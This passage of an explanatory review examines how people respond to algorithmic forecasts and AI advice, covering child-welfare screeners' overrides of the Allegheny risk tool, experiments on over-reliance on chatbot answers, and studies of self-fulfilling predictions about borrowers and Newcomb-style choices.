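De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what staff did while the tool was faulty. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a parent with a criminal record as having none. The researchers recalculated each score from the correct records and compared it with the score staff had seen. The two scores were usually equal or close. The analysis covered 11,802 reports for which staff had seen a score and could choose whether to investigate.

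When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. If staff had followed the displayed scores blindly, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Investigators opened service cases for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families they visited in the same score range.

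The researchers also looked at families whose correct score made investigation mandatory. Staff investigated about the same share of these families regardless of the score displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. These cases show little sign that falsely low scores caused omission errors.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with that label, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time they rejected the label. Below the highest scores, staff investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. Some of these investigations may have been commission errors. Staff may also have been more willing to investigate unnecessarily than to risk missing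 a child in danger.

### Why the fault is useful but limited evidence

The fault created a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes one thing much as an experimenter would. The fault changed the number on the screen but not the telephone call or the family's records. Researchers could not ethically plant wrong scores in reports about real children, so this was a rare chance to see how trained staff would respond to them.

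But the fault did not affect families at random. A false zero can only replace information that was on record, so families whose scores were too low probably had longer histories than other families with the same displayed score. Some recalculated scores also differed because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call.

Missing records are also a relatively easy error to catch, because staff could still open the county database and see the earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero. If the tool had used every record correctly and still made a poor forecast, they could not have looked up the right answer. The "correct" score in this study is only the forecast the tool would have made without the fault, and it may also have been wrong about the family.

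The study also does not show that staff noticed the errors. Staff who paid little attention to the score and relied on the records would still have made decisions that matched the correct score better than the displayed one, because the correct score came from the same records.

The screeners took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, staff investigated 58 per cent of families whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. Yet if the mandatory label had caused the rise, staff should have investigated less often when the fault removed the label, and they did not. Perhaps the tool's arrival made staff read records more carefully, or perhaps they would have investigated the families affected by the fault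 anyway.

The result may also depend on experience. These screeners had learned the job without a score, and people hired after the tool arrived might find it harder to work without one.

### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

Overrides can be judged on their fairness as well as on whether they catch errors. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made with the tool to decisions based on its score alone, assuming that every family with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. They found that the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 points under the score alone.

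The county then supplied better data, and the same researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). This table uses the new data. The last row is calculated from the number of children whose score made investigation mandatory.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
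|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

With a cut-off of 15, relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating many more children than the staff did, which makes the comparison less even. But the tool's gap would also have been larger than the staff's under the much stricter rule in the last row.

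The table does not show that staff were trying to correct the tool. The gap in their own decisions hardly changed when the tool was introduced, so they may have kept making similar decisions. A smaller gap is also not always fairer, because one group of children may be in greater danger than another.

It is also unclear whether the staff were more accurate than the tool alone. The original analysis found the tool ahead by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but with the new data the staff were ahead by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion. They counted an investigation as correct if the child left home within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. But the decision to investigate affects both outcomes, so nobody knows what would have happened to these children if the tool alone had decided.

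*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap was still 6 points. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk families, for whom investigation was usually the default.

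This suggests that the staff's discretion had contributed to unequal treatment, and that the default reduced it. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful. A Stanford evaluation for the county, summarised in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), estimated that the tool and related policy changes removed 32 per cent of the investigation gap, but this result was not statistically significant. The table above shows almost no narrowing, though it covers a shorter period and counts children instead of reports.

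These results are compatible with those of Cheng's team, who compared the staff with a tool acting alone. Staff using the tool may have treated the two groups more equally than the staff or the tool would have alone.

### What screeners knew about a family

Cheng and colleagues watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work in July 2021 and interviewed them to find out why staff disagreed with the tool. Staff considered everything they knew about a case and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of another paper on interviews with the county's screeners, they used details of the allegation to work out what had caused a family's problems.

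Suppose two families each score 16 because of reports from several years ago. One caller says a father has started drinking again and left a baby alone overnight. The other says a ten-year-old came to school without a coat. A screener can take this difference into account, but the score doesn't reflect it because it is calculated from county records.

Screeners and the tool also assess different risks. A screener may be worried about whether a child is safe tonight, while the tool estimates the risk of removal over two years. She can therefore accept the forecast and still override the recommendation, as some judges do. Doctors who know a patient's history may likewise have information that an AI lacks, but their diagnosis and the AI's output concern the same disease.

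The interviews are weaker evidence about the overrides in the table. They took place at least three years later, and the researchers showed staff figures on the racial gaps before asking for their thoughts. Staff may have come up with plausible explanations for decisions they no longer remembered.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) avoids this problem by using word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. These objections may often be right, but a caseworker could raise them against almost any score, so they don't help much to distinguish good overrides from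 bad ones.

Some screeners in Allegheny County felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. They did not know which facts it used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different information to find out.

### When discretion adds bias

Decision-makers can also follow a forecast more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. In three Dutch experiments, participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs that it might be wrong. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any experiment. This counts against algorithm appreciation but does not rule out automation bias, because people could give too much weight to both sources.

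In the second experiment, the 904 participants showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits.

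Staff who follow a score selectively can create a racial gap even if the score is fair. Suppose a tool correctly recommends investigating 100 families in each of two groups. If staff accept 90 recommendations for one group and 70 for the other, their overrides create a gap of 20 families. But if the tool overestimates the risk for one group, perhaps because its members have more contact with public services, staff should override it more often for that group. A difference in override rates could therefore reflect either staff bias or a correction of the tool's error.

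A score can also weaken a stereotype. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which access to a risk score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. However, only 4 per cent of children in that system were Black, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so the result may not hold in a place like Allegheny County.

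In that experiment, access to the score also reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. In an early analysis, staff who could see the score were less likely than those who could not to investigate high-risk families and more likely to investigate low-risk ones, so they did not achieve the reduction by obeying the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the score may have let screeners concentrate on other important details of the allegations.

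An override is easiest to defend when it rests on a specific fact that the score left out and someone else can check, such as a missing record or a caller's account of a baby left alone. A general feeling that the algorithm gives too much weight to the past is harder to test, and staff may act on it for some families and not for others. Screeners in Allegheny County have had little chance to learn which of their overrides were sound, because they did not find out what happened to families after their recommendations. In 2024 the county said it planned to tell them when their overrides might be improving or worsening decisions.

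## Chatbot users and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Child-welfare screeners have to decide whether to investigate a family even when they are unsure. But someone who asks a chatbot a factual question can usually admit that she doesn't know the answer. Psychologists call this suspending judgement, and it protects people from acting on a guess. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still suspend judgement when an AI offers them an answer.

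### Six film questions

Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. Because the researchers had chosen details that people rarely describe online, the model usually invented an answer.

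In experiment 1a, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used answers recorded from the first. Participants saw these answers only if they asked, except in experiment 4, where an answer appeared automatically beside every question. In experiments 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

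| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment, with a reminder at every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
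| 4, automatic advice, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, automatic advice, payment with reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid condition of experiment 4, the share of wrong answers rose from 38 per cent without AI to 92 per cent with it. About 33 points of that rise came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and the other 20 came from people who would otherwise have been right.

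Many participants seem to have copied the AI's answers. One of its three recorded answers about a cartoon turtle was "green", which the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have got about 6 per cent right on average, and these participants got 7 per cent right.

Showing the advice automatically made little difference. This is unsurprising, because participants in experiment 3 who had to ask for advice requested it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions when they were not paid for accuracy.

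### Payment for accuracy

Marcoccia and colleagues expected payment to make people decline to answer more often, and expected the AI to weaken this effect. Payment had no significant effect in experiment 2. In experiment 3, where each question came with a reminder of the payment, payment raised the rate of declining by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. The effect of payment did not differ significantly with and without AI in any of the three experiments.

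Payment made people rely less on the AI. In experiment 3, participants asked for its advice on 4.5 questions with payment, compared with 5.3 without it, and they were right more often. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so those who were paid may have trusted their own memory more or searched the internet.

Even so, people with AI answered far more often than was in their interest. Based on the averages in experiment 4, a participant would have lost about 4 cents under the payment rule without the AI's answers and 39 cents with them.

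### Confidence and the threshold for answering

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without payment, participants' average confidence in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With payment, it was 37.7 and 73.5. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports this rise alongside a fall from 44 to 3 per cent in the rate at which participants declined to answer, but the second result is from experiment 1b. In experiment 2, that rate fell from 17 to 1 per cent, perhaps because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

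Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings suggest more simply that people believed the AI. If their threshold alone had fallen, they would have given more answers that they were unsure of, and their average confidence would have stayed low. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone more than 50 per cent sure. People with an average confidence of 73.5 therefore had no obvious reason to decline, though they were badly mistaken about how much they knew.

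It is harder to say whether the participants were also unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, because its answers were usually wrong. But nobody told the participants this, and a chatbot might seem a better source on films than their own memory. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots in July 2026, all three got one question wrong but were often right on the others. A participant who didn't know the uniform's colour and had no evidence against the AI overrelied on it without necessarily showing automation bias. The evidence of bias is stronger for people who would have answered correctly alone, since they gave up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

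The experiments cannot show how often AI harms people's judgement in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that the model would get wrong. With a more accurate model, the same fall in "I don't know" answers could mean that people had learned the right answer. Nobody has tested whether these answers fall by as much when the AI is usually right. The questions were also trivial, and without payment a wrong answer had no consequences, so people may be more willing to say "I don't know" when a mistake matters.

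### Right and wrong answers compared

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven questions from a test in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs 20p, but it costs 10p. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

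The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory. The third had 450 online, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This table gives the results for both:

| Measure | First experiment | Third, no payment or feedback | Third, payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
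| Correct when the chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed its right answer, if consulted | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed its wrong answer, if consulted | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |

Participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When it was wrong, they still followed it four times out of five. Payment and feedback together considerably reduced how often participants followed wrong answers, but they still did much worse with a wrong chatbot than without one. Because the same people received both, the experiment does not show which helped.

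In a second experiment with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong answers no more often than participants without a time limit (72.3 per cent compared with 74.6 per cent), but they answered fewer questions correctly.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they count surrender in 73 per cent of the cases where people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer. People rejected the chatbot's answer and got the question right in 20 per cent of these cases, and rejected it but still got the question wrong in the other 7 per cent.

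The 73 per cent figure probably overstates how often people surrendered to the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to give by themselves. Someone who worked through the notebook problem, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of harm, because it allows for the mistakes people make alone.

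In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that was right half of the time also raised people's average accuracy, from about 46 to 51 per cent, because right answers raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 14. If people responded the same way to a chatbot of any accuracy, one that was right 36 per cent of the time would leave their average accuracy unchanged. For participants with payment and feedback, who did better alone, that figure would be 53 per cent.

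In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when it was presented as a bank's and the bank's interest was disclosed. Advice from people who were paid to persuade had significantly less effect.

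Confidence also rose in Shaw and Nave's experiments, from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent in the first. In the third, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people using AI tools such as ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but overestimated how well they had done.

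### Effort as a barrier to correction

People who suspect that an AI is wrong may still let its answer stand if correcting it takes work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found this pattern in the 2,784-person annotation experiment mentioned at the start. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, and some had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong.

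A participant may knowingly accept a wrong figure to avoid looking for the right one. This is not automation bias, but it produces the same error in the data. A company therefore cannot assume that staff who rarely correct the AI agree with it.

Saving effort does not explain why people stopped saying "I don't know" about the films, because leaving a box blank took less work than asking the AI and typing in its answer. But saving effort may explain why some people copied the answer without trying to remember the film.

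Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck's experiment. Their attitude to AI, surveyed at least a week before the task, was the best predictor of performance, and sceptics did better. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. But sceptics may do worse when the AI is usually right, since they could also reject good suggestions.

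### Judging an AI's confidence from its speed

People listen for hesitation when they take advice from each other. Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, points out in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* that AI lacks the cues people use to show how sure they are. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, she and Stephen Fleming report seven experiments in which participants watched a human or an artificial agent make decisions and estimated how confident the agent was. Participants took account of how hard each decision was, how long it took and whether it was right.

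Participants also thought that artificial agents were more confident than humans who performed equally well. This happened in visual judgements and general knowledge, but not in categorising emotions. Changing what participants believed about an agent's accuracy changed how confident they thought it was, so they seem to have assumed from the start that machines are good at factual tasks.

Speed is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer is right, because speed also depends on the model and on how busy the company's computers are. But NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* reports that brief delays made a chatbot's responses seem more thoughtful and useful.

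An AI can also say how confident it is, but this helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people were more likely to accept recommendations given with high confidence, even wrong ones. When the AI expressed too little confidence, people rejected correct recommendations.

### When advice lowers confidence

An experiment published in August 2026 found the opposite effect on confidence. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School had 440 people play a money-sharing game (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*). After a short conversation, each participant decided how much to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence. Participants then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers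 had set above or below their own. They then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

People were less confident in their predictions after receiving the advice, and confidence fell most among those who rejected the advice and kept their original predictions.

The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have happened anyway when people gave a second rating. This could also explain part of the larger fall among those who rejected the advice, if they had started with higher ratings and so had further to fall. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 14 per cent of those who were confident moved towards the advice, compared with 48 per cent of those who were not.

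The two kinds of experiment also involved different tasks. Most participants knew little about the film details, and the AI gave them something to write. In the money-sharing game, everyone had already committed to a prediction, and the advice always contradicted it. They were also predicting another person's behaviour, and people may not assume that a machine is good at this.

The same advice can raise one person's confidence and lower another's even if both reason perfectly. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer a yes-or-no question, and an AI that they both believe to be right 75 per cent of the time disagrees with them. If its errors are independent of theirs, each should divide the odds on their own answer by three:

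new odds on own answer = old odds × (0.25 / 0.75)

Anna was 80 per cent sure, so her odds fall from 4 to 1.33. She keeps her answer but is only 57 per cent sure of it. Ben was 60 per cent sure, so his odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5. He switches to the AI's answer and is 67 per cent sure of it, more than he was of his own. Someone with no idea of the answer would go from 50 to 75 per cent sure of the AI's answer.

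Anna resembles the people who rejected the advice in the money-sharing game, and Ben resembles those who adopted the AI's answers about films. The comparison is inexact because people in the game predicted an amount of money, so they could move partway towards the advice and remain unsure of the result.

Both changes in confidence are reasonable if the AI is right 75 per cent of the time. On the film questions it was nearly always wrong, so people became more confident as their answers got worse.

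## People who are told what has been predicted about them

A person who learns of a forecast about herself may behave differently because of it. If her new behaviour helps make the forecast come true, the forecast is self-fulfilling.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagines a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and ruin it by rushing to withdraw their savings. Forecasts of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit.

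Merton was mainly interested in forecasts about people. In one of his examples, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, partly because they expected them to break strikes. With few other jobs open to them, many Black workers did take strikers' jobs, and the unionists saw this as proof. Merton calls the result a "reign of error", because the forecaster can cite events as evidence that he was right from the beginning. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a student hears that she will fail, studies harder and passes.

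Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved wrongly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but this is not a self-fulfilling prophecy because they know that is the reason.

Self-fulfilling predictions may have a weaker effect than the stories suggest. According to Biggs, there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent American banks. In classroom experiments, researchers led teachers to expect more of randomly chosen pupils. Of those pupils, 63 per cent later scored above the other pupils' median on an IQ test, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This result came from the most favourable conditions, and teachers' expectations in ordinary classrooms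 are usually accurate.

### Whether a published forecast can be right

If publishing a forecast changes the outcome, it may seem that no published forecast can be right. In the 1950s, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed otherwise. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, their argument uses a response function R, which gives the outcome that follows each possible forecast ŷ. A published forecast is right if

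ŷ = R(ŷ)

Suppose a college forecasts what share of its students will finish a course, and announcing the forecast affects how hard they try. If the forecast is ŷ, the share who finish is R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. A forecast of 90 per cent would be wrong, because 75 per cent would finish, but a forecast of 60 per cent would be correct. A correct forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, R is then an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

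When a person is told a yes-or-no forecast about herself, it may be that neither answer can stay true. Someone who always does the opposite of what she hears will prove either forecast wrong. In other cases, more than one forecast can come true. If depositors believe whatever they hear about a bank, this may happen with both "it will survive" and "it will fail".

Accuracy is a poor test of a published forecast, because the forecast can change the outcome. Suppose that announcing a 50 per cent completion rate leads half of the students to finish, while announcing 100 per cent leads all of them to finish. Both forecasts are right on average, but the first leaves each student's result as uncertain as a coin toss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that forecasts can agree statistically with the outcomes they help to produce and still have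 the largest possible expected error, once their own influence is taken into account.

### Borrowers who learn their own prediction

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested how people respond to a prediction about themselves. Their 566 online participants played the borrower in an investment game. An investor with 10 units could keep them all or hand them all over. If she handed them over, the borrower received 30 units and could return any amount, including nothing. Each unit was worth 10 cents, and the investors were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

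Borrowers first filled in a questionnaire without knowing its purpose. A machine-learning model used 12 of their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units (a favourable prediction) or 10 or fewer (an unfavourable one). Each borrower then decided how much to return under each prediction, before learning which one the model had made about her. This let the researchers observe how people respond to a wrong prediction without lying to them.

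Some borrowers learned that the investor had seen the prediction before investing, and others that she had not. For two further groups, the prediction came from human experts. A fifth group received no prediction and returned 12.15 units on average. This table gives the averages for the other four:

| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Returned if favourable | Returned if unfavourable |
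|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |
| Experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |

Borrowers moved towards the algorithm's prediction whether it was favourable or unfavourable. Those who knew that the investor had also seen an unfavourable prediction returned 9.13 units, 3.02 fewer than borrowers with no prediction (12.15). Knowing the prediction accounted for 1.70 units of this fall (12.15 − 10.45), and knowing that the investor had seen it too accounted for the other 1.32 (10.45 − 9.13).

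After adjustment for differences between the groups, such as age and attitude to risk, the whole fall was 2.71 units and significant (p < 0.01). The smaller part, due to the investor's knowledge, was also significant (p < 0.04). The larger part, 1.40 units due to knowing the prediction, was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weaker than the usual standard.

The same is true of favourable predictions. They significantly raised repayments, by 1.30 units, when the investor had seen them. Knowing the prediction accounted for 1.07 units of this, which was again significant only at the 10 per cent level. The investor's knowledge made no significant difference.

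The evidence is stronger for people whose prediction was wrong. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to divide borrowers into more and less generous types. When the investor had seen the prediction, generous borrowers with an unfavourable one returned 9.49 units, compared with 13.73 for those without a prediction. Less generous borrowers with a favourable prediction returned 12.46 units, compared with 9.41 for those without one. Wrong predictions also significantly affected both types when the investor had not seen them. Correct predictions had no significant effect.

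The survey question correctly classified only 63 per cent of borrowers without a prediction, so "wrong" is approximate here. Generous borrowers also had less reason to respond to a favourable prediction, since they already returned nearly half of the 30 units.

### Anchoring and moral wiggle room

Bauer and Gill explain the two parts of the fall differently. They attribute the first to anchoring, which also drew pathologists towards an AI's figure. On their account, the borrower takes her own score as a first indication of how people are expected to behave in this situation, and does not move far enough away from it.

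They attribute the second part to "moral wiggle room", an ambiguity that lets people act selfishly without feeling guilty. An investor who sees an unfavourable prediction and invests anyway may trust the borrower, or she may not care much about getting her money back. The second interpretation gives the borrower an excuse to keep more.

Borrowers' beliefs fit this account. Those without a prediction thought the investor expected 12.56 units back. Those with an unfavourable prediction from the algorithm thought she expected 9.14 if she had not seen the prediction and 5.79 if she had. The last figure implies a belief that the investor knowingly gave up 10 units to get back fewer than six, which is odd but would excuse a low repayment. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, the predictions had almost no remaining effect on repayments.

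However, borrowers reported their beliefs after deciding how much to return. Some may have chosen an amount first and then found an expectation to justify it. Bauer and Gill acknowledge other possible explanations. One is that borrowers came to see themselves as a different kind of person, an effect other researchers have studied directly. But if borrowers had taken the prediction as news about themselves, those who trusted it more should have changed their beliefs more, and they did not.

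Borrowers considered both predictions one after the other, which may have suggested that their two answers should differ. This may also have exaggerated the effect of knowing the prediction, since people without a prediction gave only one answer. The objection applies less to the effect of the investor's knowledge, because everyone in the groups being compared answered twice.

### Predictions from human experts

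The experts' predictions came from a rule based on the judgements of 35 researchers. When the investor had not seen the prediction, borrowers responded similarly to the algorithm's predictions and the experts', so people seem to anchor on their own score whether or not an algorithm produced it.

When the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway, borrowers returned significantly more if the prediction came from experts (12.03 units) than if it came from the algorithm (9.13 units). Borrowers thought the investor expected little in both cases (6.37 and 5.79 units), which gave them an excuse to keep the money, but they used that excuse only when the investor had overruled the algorithm.

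Bauer and Gill's explanation is that borrowers thought investors trusted experts more than the algorithm. An investor who ignores a warning they trust seems especially kind, and people feel obliged to return kindness. On average, borrowers guessed that investors would expect the experts to be right 73.1 per cent of the time and the algorithm 63.6 per cent. Bauer and Gill call this belief that others distrust algorithms "second-order algorithm aversion". The belief was mistaken, because investors expected the experts and the algorithm to be about equally accurate (66.0 and 66.9 per cent). Borrowers may also have found it more satisfying to prove a human wrong than an algorithm.

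If this explanation is right, it matters what a scored person is told about an override. A loan officer may approve an applicant with a low score because he knows she has just found a steady job. If the applicant learns only about the score and the approval, she may conclude that he ignores the scores. Bauer and Gill suggest telling people why a decision-maker overrode their score, but they did not test this.

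### A model that improves because people know its predictions

Disclosure also made the model more accurate, because borrowers moved towards its predictions. A standard measure of accuracy takes one random borrower who returned more than 10 units and one who did not, and gives the chance that the model ranks the first higher. Guessing would score 0.5. The same model scored 0.567 among borrowers who received no prediction and 0.603 among those who knew that the investor had seen it.

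The gain is small, but it could mislead a bank that checks its model against what borrowers do. The model would seem to have improved, which would make overriding it seem less wise. Bauer and Gill warn that this could encourage automation bias, and that a model retrained on such data could learn its own mistakes as facts. A wrong score could also become harder to challenge. If an applicant pays late because she heard that the bank expected it, her late payment will seem to confirm the score.

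None of this happened in the experiment, which lasted one round and involved a few dollars. Real borrowers have contracts and future loans to think about, so they have less freedom to behave as predicted. The experiment also does not show how long the effect lasts. The law increasingly requires disclosure, and Bauer and Gill do not oppose it. They suggest presenting a score as a probability and letting people correct the data about them before anyone calculates the score.

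### Two boxes and a prediction already made

Borrowers in that game knew what each prediction was. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) found that people also change their behaviour when they know only that an AI has made a prediction about them. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, adapt Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

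A participant sees two boxes, A and B. She can take both or only Box B, and she keeps what she finds. Box A contains $1. She learns that an AI has already predicted her choice, but not what it predicted. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in Box B.

| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
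|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1 more. Someone who takes only Box B therefore gives up a certain dollar.

In the first study, 41 per cent of participants gave up the dollar and took only Box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the shares were 42 per cent among people who had chatted with the AI beforehand and 45 per cent among people who had not, compared with 15.3 per cent for a random device. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with a random device (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

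Naito and Shirado report that choosing one box reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent. In the two studies, 42.9 per cent of participants with the AI took only Box B and gave up the $1 in the other box, an average loss of 43 cents across all participants with the AI. This is 10.7 per cent of the $4 available if Box B is always full and 42.9 per cent of the $1 available if it is always empty. But the calculation assumes that everyone would otherwise take both boxes, and 18 per cent of people with a random device took only one. The loss due to the AI is therefore nearer 6 to 25 per cent.

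The third study replaced the boxes with imagined situations. In one, a company predicts whether the participant will go to interviews elsewhere, and offers her a job only if it predicts that she will not. After the company has made its final decision, she has to choose whether to accept an interview with an equally attractive company. Refusing cannot affect the first company's decision, so it is like leaving Box A behind.

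Across three such situations, 303 participants made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 10.6 per cent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one and 36.6 per cent when human experts had. The AI predictions influenced choices significantly less than the expert predictions did (p = 0.032).

The difference may partly reflect dislike of AI. One participant did not want to work for a company that used AI to guess whether applicants would interview elsewhere. Someone who feels that way has a good reason to accept the other interview, whatever the AI predicted.

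### Whether taking one box is irrational

Naito and Shirado do not regard taking only Box B as irrational in itself. It can be the better choice for someone who reasons evidentially, which means treating her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Suppose she thinks the AI's prediction matches her choice with probability p. Her expected earnings are then:

only Box B: 3p

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

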